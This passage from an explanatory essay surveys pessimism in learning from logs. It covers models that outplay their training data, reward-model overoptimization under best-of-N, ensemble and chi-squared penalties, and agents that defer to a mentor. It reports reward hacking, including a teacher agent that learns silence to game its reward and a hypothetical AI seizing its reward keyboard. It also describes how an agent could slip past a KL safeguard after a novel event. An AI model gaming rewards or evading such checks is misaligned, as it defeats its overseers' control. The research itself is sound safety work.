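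Part of the benefit seems to come from the first small step, which produces a policy that stays near the data and supplies the targets for estimating values. When Choi and colleagues still took four steps but kept each later policy close to the first one instead of the one before it, the average score barely changed.

### Outplaying the players in the records

A model trained to imitate players can sometimes play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games between players rated below a chosen limit. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, with no information about which moves were good. Models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 played at a rating of about 1,500, but the model trained with a limit of 1,500 did not play better than the people whose games it learned from.

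The gain depends on how the model chooses from its predictions. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies will also be right 40% of the time. One that always plays the most common move will be right every time. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, the best move's probability here becomes

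$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times0.1^2}=0.73$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player contributes equally to every position, this works only when the temperature is lowered. A model that imitates the players exactly gets the average of their results, which can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote, which removes mistakes that the players don't share.

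If 60% of the players fall for the same trap and 40% find the best move, the vote picks the wrong move every time. More games from similar players won't help. This may be why the model with the 1,500 limit did not improve on its players. Players rated 1,000 may play like players rated 1,500 with extra random mistakes, but players rated 1,500 may share misunderstandings. Moves did vary less in the games as the limit rose, but this is only indirect evidence. Better players might agree more often because they are right, and the measurement covered only positions that occur in many games.

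Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from a few positions where avoiding a blunder matters a lot. The model also chose the engine Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. In StarCraft, a temperature of 0.8 raised the imitation agent's win rate against the built-in opponent from 84% to 88%.

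All of this improvement stays within the support of the data, because the most common move is by definition one that people play. Favoring common moves makes a rare one like move 37 even less likely. If a popular move has a probability of 30% and a rare one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the popular move is 3,000 times as likely, and halving the temperature makes it 9 million times as likely. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

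In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this and two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained a language model on texts by simulated experts about invented people and places. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. Even if the experts share misconceptions, a model can do better than any of them if each writes mainly about what they know.

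The last way is to combine facts. If one expert knows somebody's town of birth and another knows which country that town is in, a model could name the country of birth although neither expert can. This resembles stitching, and it depends on the facts fitting together in the same way in new cases. The model can answer questions that none of its sources could, but a vote among them can't confirm its answers.

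### Human records, machine records and new games

Competitive Pokémon offers a more direct comparison with human players. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 475,000 human battles. The best agent trained only on these records had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on a public website, depending on the version of the game. After millions of battles between the agents were added to the training data, this rose to between 64% and 80%, compared with 74% to 90% for the best humans. The agent ranked among the top 10% of active players.

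New games did not always help. When an agent practised against recent versions of itself with realistic teams, it became much better at beating itself but did not consistently improve against people. In replays, it appeared to play as if every opponent were a copy of itself. Grigsby and colleagues got better results from battles with deliberately unusual teams, which the agent was less likely to confuse with human ones.

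Logs can also contain superhuman play. *Chessformer* (2026) describes models trained on a fixed set of games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, using search. Games from two different types of network produced almost equally strong models, which suggests that the strength of the recorded play matters far more than the type of network that generated it. A model can therefore become superhuman by imitating superhuman games, but someone first has to generate those games through search and play.

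In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), an agent using the language model GLM-5.3 learned from replays of other programs' matches. In a Pacman competition it reached first place, above every program it could have studied. In Miracle it placed 15th after learning from replays and 26th after learning from its own matches, but in AntWar it placed 19th with replays and 5th with its own matches. Other players' records can evidently help a learner improve after its own games no longer do. Each game had only one comparison, so the differences may be partly luck. The agent's rank came from real matches, so its improvement did not have to be estimated from the replays.

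Rawat cites a 2021 proof by Andrea Zanette that, in problems like the branching tree described earlier, a learner limited to a log can need exponentially more data than one that can run new trials.

### Candidates that can be checked

In mathematics, a candidate can be judged even if it doesn't resemble past successes. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which one of its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The release includes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the accepted proof covers one counterexample, while the papers assert that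 there are infinitely many.

The papers reach the result by two routes, and only one has a Lean proof so far. The other uses a method that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted by it but jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and has started a project to write one. Though an expert in the method, Morrison would rather have the proof checked than rely on how plausible it looks.

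A reliable checker also removes the optimizer's curse. It never accepts a wrong proof, so searching through more candidates does no harm. If it accepted one wrong proof in a thousand, about ten out of 10,000 wrong proofs would pass, and a longer search would find more. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the computer checks only the proof.

Games are nearly as easy to check, provided the simulator is accurate. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by playing against itself. The researchers tested the simulator on records of the agent's rated games on the public website, and it reproduced all 1,136 games that contained any moves. Results against new opponents can still differ, as they did for the Pokémon agents, but the rules will be the same.

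The rules of Go give a program an exact simulator, but records of patients' treatment do not. A program could search the ICU-Sepsis simulator for unusual treatments as thoroughly as AlphaGo searched for moves. But the simulator's builders assumed the effects of rare treatments, so simulating another million patients would only reproduce those assumptions.

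## Language models: choosing the answer a reward model scores highest

No program can check a summary or a piece of advice the way Lean checks a proof. Developers of language models therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training looks for scores $r$ that fit their choices, usually by assuming that

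$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher then wins 73% of comparisons. The reward model can select the highest-scoring of several new answers, or reinforcement learning can use its scores to train the language model further.

Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the comparisons are the logged data. Nobody has judged the new answers, so their scores are only estimates, and the answer with the highest score is likely to be overrated.

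### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N* selection has three steps. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose a language model's answers come in three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Impressive but wrong | 1% | 2 | 0 |

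The reward model is right about 99% of the answers. But best-of-N returns an impressive wrong answer whenever there is at least one among the N, which has a probability of $1-0.99^N$. Otherwise it returns a good answer if there is one. The averages are:

| N | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
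| 256 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

As the number of sampled answers grows, the reward model's top score keeps rising, but the quality of the chosen answer peaks at about 16 samples. With 64, the chosen answer is worse on average than the first one sampled.

A fall in true quality as the score rises is worse than the optimizer's curse in its simplest form, where more candidates mean more disappointment but the highest estimate is still the best choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if scores were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality would rise by a fixed fraction of each extra point of score, the same fraction as in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers with the highest scores. This can happen if longer answers were usually better in the training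 data and the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond that of any answer people judged.

### An experiment with a model in place of people

Measuring true quality at every stage would take very many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. They then either selected answers with high proxy scores or trained a language model to produce them, and measured how the gold score changed.

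They measured how far each policy had moved from the original language model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give it, and averages the result over the new policy's answers. For best-of-N it is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

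$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If quality peaks at 16 answers, it returns to its starting level at about 4,200, a much slower decline than in the example above. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

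Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment didn't produce an explicit law for the amount of data. A larger language model gained less from the selection than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

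Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the language model close to the original. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score at any distance from the original model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model is also only a model. The experiment can't detect cases where people themselves prefer an answer that merely looks right.

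### Later experiments

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much.

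Researchers don't need a gold model for questions with known answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, answer school maths problems from the GSM8K test. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

How much harm comes from choosing the highest-scoring answer depends on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had another small model, Phi-3-Mini, answer each GSM8K problem 8,192 times. Compared with picking an answer at random, choosing with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while choosing with the largest raised it by 13.1%. Both language models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much the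 best systems lose.

### A lower bound for preferences

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adapt the lower confidence bound to human comparisons. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and assume that its true score is a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot\phi$. Fitting the comparisons gives estimated weights $\hat\theta$. Apart from a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible, the pessimistic score is

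$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi-v)\;-\;f\sqrt{(\phi-v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi-v)}$$

where $v$ holds the features of a reference answer and $f$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the differences between the answers that people compared. If many comparisons involved the kind of difference that separates an answer from the reference, the square root is small and so is the penalty.

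Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers and two features that matter. Suppose the features are flattery and citing a source:

| Answer | Flattering | Cites a source | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare answers A and B 9,999 times, and B and C once. There is a 27% chance that the one person who compares B with C prefers B. If so, the fitted weights raise the scores of flattering answers, and the highest estimate belongs to A or B, which are both at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B would never correct this, because both are flattering.

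With C as the reference, C's pessimistic score is zero. The flattering answers get a huge penalty because only one comparison provides evidence about flattery. Nobody has ever judged D, but it differs from C only in citing a source, and the 9,999 comparisons measure the value of citing a source with a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting two standard errors leaves D with a score of about 0.06, so the rule will usually choose D.

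This relies on a source adding as much value to a plain answer as to a flattering one. The formula also needs fixed features and linear scores, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network reward model. For nonlinear scores, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker error bound, part of which doesn't shrink with more data. They suggest approximations such as conservative Q-learning, or the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model.

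### Penalising disagreement and unfamiliarity

Another approximation is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested scoring each answer by the lowest score any model gives it, and by the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score did not decline with either method, but it did with plain averaging when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

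Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.4, 1.6 and 2.5, and another 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The first answer has the higher average, but the lowest-score rule picks the second. Now suppose the people who made the comparisons favored long answers. All three reward models will have learned that preference, and may score a long, wrong answer 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. That answer scores highest under either penalty. The resampled models in the refugee simulation had the same problem.

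*Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce this kind of failure without eliminating it. In the more favourable tests, a gold model supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its mistakes counted as correct and the tests may have missed some shared errors.

Ensembles also take a lot of computing. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and got gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. This saves a lot of computing, but sharing a network probably makes the scores' errors more alike.

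Yu and colleagues avoid the ensemble by measuring how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. On a new answer, a large prediction error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the score. These are the accuracies with 512 answers per problem:

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
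|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty clearly helps, but on the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K problems, so it was not tailored to the other tests.

Formatting explains part of the result. The instructions were to give the final answer in a fixed format, but the reward model gave high scores to long explanations that left it out. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer of this kind from near the top of 1,000 answers to 996th place. Unfamiliar answers were often bad here, so a test like this can't show how the penalty would affect an answer that is unfamiliar because its reasoning is better.

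Enlarging the small network made its predictions of the representations more accurate but made the chosen answers slightly worse, apparently because it could then also predict the representations of unfamiliar answers.

### Why the usual penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty doesn't grow fast enough. If a policy makes an answer 100 times more likely than before, the logarithm of that ratio is only 4.6. They add a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which uses the ratio itself:

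$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original language model and $y$ is an answer. The reason for squaring the ratio comes from a standard inequality. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on answer $y$, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on the original model's answers. Then

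$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon=\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}}\;\varepsilon$$

So the chi-squared divergence limits how much the reward model can overrate a policy on average. Penalising it is therefore a form of pessimism.

The 2024 paper applies this during training by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a common method. The reward needed to make an answer $z$ times more likely grows with $\log z$ in the original method and with $z+\log z$ in the new version. At $z=100$, the two expressions equal 4.6 and 104.6.

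The 2025 paper applies the chi-squared penalty when choosing an answer. Maximising the average score minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ gives the policy

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the score and $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To use it, the method draws a batch of answers to estimate $\lambda$, then goes through answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. The user gets the first one accepted.

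In the example with three kinds of answer, setting $\beta$ to 0.065 makes $\lambda$ equal to 0.5. Ordinary answers get a weight of zero, good ones 7.7 and impressive wrong ones 23. The method then returns a good answer 77% of the time and a wrong one 23% of the time, for an average quality of 0.77. This average is no better than that of best-of-16, but it stays the same however many answers the language model writes.

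A KL penalty can't achieve this at any strength. Its weights grow exponentially with the score, so a setting that gives good answers much more weight than ordinary ones gives impressive wrong answers even more. Its best average quality is 0.555, compared with 0.545 for an answer picked at random.

### When best-of-N fails

Huang and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the regret of best-of-N, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most about

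$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. $C$ is a coverage coefficient that averages the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the answers of the best policy $\pi^*$. If the best policy always gives an answer that the language model gives one time in 16, $C$ is 16. The first term falls with N, because a good answer is more likely to turn up.

The second term rises because a reward model with a small average error can still be far off on rare answers. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on answers with a total probability of $1/N$, which it overrates by $e$. Its mean squared error is then $e^2/N$. If that is at most $\varepsilon^2$, $e$ can be as large as $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. With $N$ tries, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of those answers appears.

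With $C=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best N is about 220, which gives a regret bound of 0.22. By 10,000 answers the bound has reached 1 and guarantees nothing. With the right $\beta$, the pessimistic method's bound is about $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, or 0.04, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken it. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee much less regret than this, and that on some problems best-of-N can't match the pessimistic method for any N.

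The right $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, which nobody knows in practice. Anyone who tunes $\beta$ on questions with known answers could tune N the same way. But a badly chosen $\beta$ does less harm than a badly chosen N, because its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

In the tests with Phi-3-Mini, pessimism helped most when the reward model was poor. With the smallest reward model, the pessimistic method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.9% over a random answer, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest, the pessimistic method raised accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-8,192 raised it by 13.1%. Across three tests and four reward models, the pessimistic method scored higher in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparisons also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ they found but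 kept N fixed at 8,192.

Huang and colleagues suspect that tests graded only as right or wrong understate pessimism's advantage over best-of-N. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal on such tests. They expect a larger gap when the reasoning is graded too, as with a written proof.

### Rare answers that deserve their high scores

Suppose the reward model in the three-kinds example is right that the impressive answers are worth 2. Best-of-256 then has an average quality of 1.92. The chi-squared method with the same $\beta$ gets only 1.23, because it still returns those answers just 23% of the time. It uses only the scores and probabilities, which haven't changed, so it can't treat brilliant answers differently from wrong ones.

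Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared method too conservative because it holds back better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their evidence is that it often fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N, but this comparison concerns overall accuracy and doesn't isolate correct but unusual answers. Their own penalty can also be too strong. On GSM8K, giving familiarity 80% of the weight and the reward model 20% led to 81.0% accuracy with 512 answers, and ignoring the reward model lowered this to 79.8%. The loss is small, and on these problems a better answer than usual rarely needs an unusual method.

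A penalty for uncertainty can discourage rare answers less than a penalty for distance does. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, D could be an answer that the language model almost never gives, and its penalty would still be small because the comparisons determine how much a source is worth. The members of an ensemble could also agree, correctly, about a rare answer. But this helps only if people's existing judgements contain information about what makes the new answer good.

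The chi-squared penalty is severe for an answer as rare as AlphaGo's move 37, which had a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the three-kinds example, even with a score of 2, a weight of 23 would raise its chance of being returned to only about 1 in 430. A more accurate reward model would justify a smaller $\beta$, but it would have to be very accurate. If the best policy always gives that answer, $C$ is 10,000, and keeping $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 requires a typical error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

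## Asking a mentor or running a small trial before adopting a new strategy

Scores and logs alone often can't show whether an unfamiliar choice is brilliant or bad, but new evidence can. Someone who is pessimistic about adopting an untried strategy can still get that evidence by asking a person who knows more or testing the strategy on a small scale.

### An agent that assumes the worst and can defer

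*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns as it acts and has a mentor available at every step. The mentor could be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent starts with a list of world models, each predicting the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

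To choose a policy, the agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal M^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent considers, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 under every model, while an untried action is worth 0.9 under a model with 90% probability and nothing under a model with 8% probability. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and tries the untried action, but if $\beta$ is 0.95, it considers both models and stays with the familiar action.

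Unlike a lower confidence bound, which depends on how many records an action has, this worst case depends on which models are still plausible given the data. An action with no records can therefore have a high worst-case value if every plausible model predicts a high value for it.

The agent also decides at each step whether to let the mentor act. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were correct. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor acts 15% of the time. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

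Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. The proof does not show how long this will take. No general limit on regret is possible, because some worlds contain traps, mistakes that no later action can repair.

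The other main result is a safety guarantee. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that has never happened, even if the designers can't define the event. The proof pairs the true world model with a second model that makes identical predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c$ of the true model's. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent always considers the second model, so any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers.

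If the true model starts with probability $w$, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With $w$ = 1/10 and $c$ = 1/1,000, keeping this below 1% requires a $\beta$ above 0.999999. A more complicated event usually has a less probable twin and needs an even higher $\beta$. The agent's list must also contain the twin, so a computer must be able to recognise the event within set limits of time and memory.

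The theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters. If no one in a clinic had ever used shock waves on a kidney stone, the agent would have a twin model that predicts disaster from doing so, and no record would contradict it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would wait for the mentor to try it first. The guarantee doesn't cover events the mentor has already caused, good or bad, so the agent could then repeat them.

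### Can the agent do better than its mentor?

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor in a simple case. The mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However high the agent's pessimism $\beta$ is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. The AI Clinician was meant to improve on doctors in a similar way, by choosing more consistently among treatments they already use.

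They also prove that as $\beta$ approaches one, the chance that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches zero, again provided a computer can recognise such actions. The agent can still take actions that the mentor takes only rarely, so this result doesn't rule out a choice like AlphaGo's move 37.

The argument for larger improvements is informal. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.99 should be able to use any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real given the evidence, and Cohen and Hutter think people miss such patterns very often. That seems right, but the safety example above needed a $\beta$ of 0.999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

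In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen acknowledges that more pessimism almost certainly makes the agent less likely to exceed human performance, and that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism we could trust. Rohin Shah replied that a safe setting might make the agent always defer, which would make it useless. In theory the requests to the mentor die out for any $\beta$ below one, but with no limit on how long that takes, the agent could still be deferring for as long as anyone cares about.

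The post also suggests that a much smaller amount of pessimism might be enough to prevent some important failures. Suppose an agent receives its reward through a keyboard in Oxford. In one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it depends only on which keys somebody presses. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second model but a very low one under the first. An agent that maximises its average reward might try it to find out which model is right, whereas a pessimistic agent that considers both will leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this only as a plausible motivation, and nobody could run the full agent because the calculations are intractable. The post proposes approximating it with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but predicts a low reward for the agent's plan.

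Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each round by the probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores, so a policy that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The requests can safely become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a method that asks for help unless the current state is close to states it has already asked about. This relies on nearby states being similarly dangerous.

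### Staying close to an imitation of trusted people

Developers of language models often use an easier safeguard, the KL penalty from the previous section, which keeps a new policy close to a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may fail even if the people the model imitates are completely trustworthy.

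A model trained to imitate trusted people may take actions that they never would. Suppose these people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is excellent by the usual training measure, with a divergence of only 0.01. But a policy that copies the imitator takes the action one time in a hundred and receives no penalty. A policy that always takes the action is penalized by log 100, or about 4.6.

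The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour and more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people will behave as they always have until a particular new event, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. No record contradicts this. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write, the imitator gives this explanation roughly a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise the reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. The total stays low because, after the first few strange actions, the imitator assigns high probability to similar ones.

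The 2020 agent relied on the same kind of unrefuted hypothesis, which supplied a worst case that kept it away from new events. Here, the hypothesis lets a reward-maximising agent misbehave with only a small penalty. More data help very little, because there is nearly always something simple that has not happened before. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A chi-squared penalty would be about 500,000 instead of 14, whether the strange behaviour was harmful or excellent.

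They also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model was capped at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added almost none. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than this agent's in 89% of cases.

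A KL budget of 10 lets a policy concentrate on behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. The experiment had only seven runs, one of which they discarded, and silence is not a catastrophe. The results support the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour incurs little KL penalty, but not the claim that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple.

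One remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the pessimistic probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of asking for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. The known limit on requests for help is that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. A probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would satisfy this and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

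No practical version of this imitator exists yet. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want something you couldn't do yourself. Others disagreed about whether rewards are a better guide to new situations than behaviour is. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps to it. But if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour may be too.

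### What a small trial is worth

A trial can provide evidence that no mentor has. Suppose a clinic's current treatment succeeds in 50% of patients. A new one has a 10% chance of succeeding in 70% and a 90% chance of succeeding in 45%. Its expected success rate is 2.5 percentage points lower, so adopting it immediately would be a mistake.

The clinic could instead give it to 100 patients and adopt it only if the success rate minus two standard errors is above 50%, which requires at least 60 successes. A 70% treatment passes this test about 99% of the time, and a 45% treatment about 0.2% of the time. Over 10,000 patients, including the 100 in the trial, the expected results are:

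| Decision | Expected change in successes |
|---|---|
| Keep the current treatment | 0 |
| Adopt the new treatment immediately | −250 |
| Try it on 100 patients, then decide | about +190 |

The trial loses 2.5 successes on average. If the treatment is good, the clinic can still get nearly all of the gain from the remaining 9,900 patients, and if it is bad, the clinic stops after 100. The clinic takes a chance only when it decides to collect data. It is still pessimistic about adoption because its adoption rule uses a lower confidence bound.

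The value of the trial depends on how many people can benefit afterwards. Here it is worth running if there will be more than about 130 later patients. If the chance of a large gain were 1% instead of 10%, the threshold would be about 2,500.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* studies this dependence for choices among a fixed set of options. Its algorithm starts by choosing the option with the highest lower bound, which suits a policy that will be used only briefly, and moves towards choosing the one with the highest upper bound as trials continue. At any point, it does nearly as well as the better of the two rules, even if nobody knows in advance when the trials will stop.

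### Choosing which policies to test

With hundreds of candidate policies, there may be time to test only a few. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine of using estimates from the log to shortlist $k$ policies, then choosing the best of them with a live A/B test, which assigns users to the policies at random. A bad policy on the shortlist harms the users assigned to it, even if it loses the test.

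Their measure, SharpeRatio@k, adapts a ratio that investors use to compare return with risk:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{best value on the shortlist}-\text{value of the behaviour policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the values on the shortlist}}$$

The measure depends on true values, so researchers can use it to compare estimators in simulations, but a company can't calculate it for its own shortlist beforehand.

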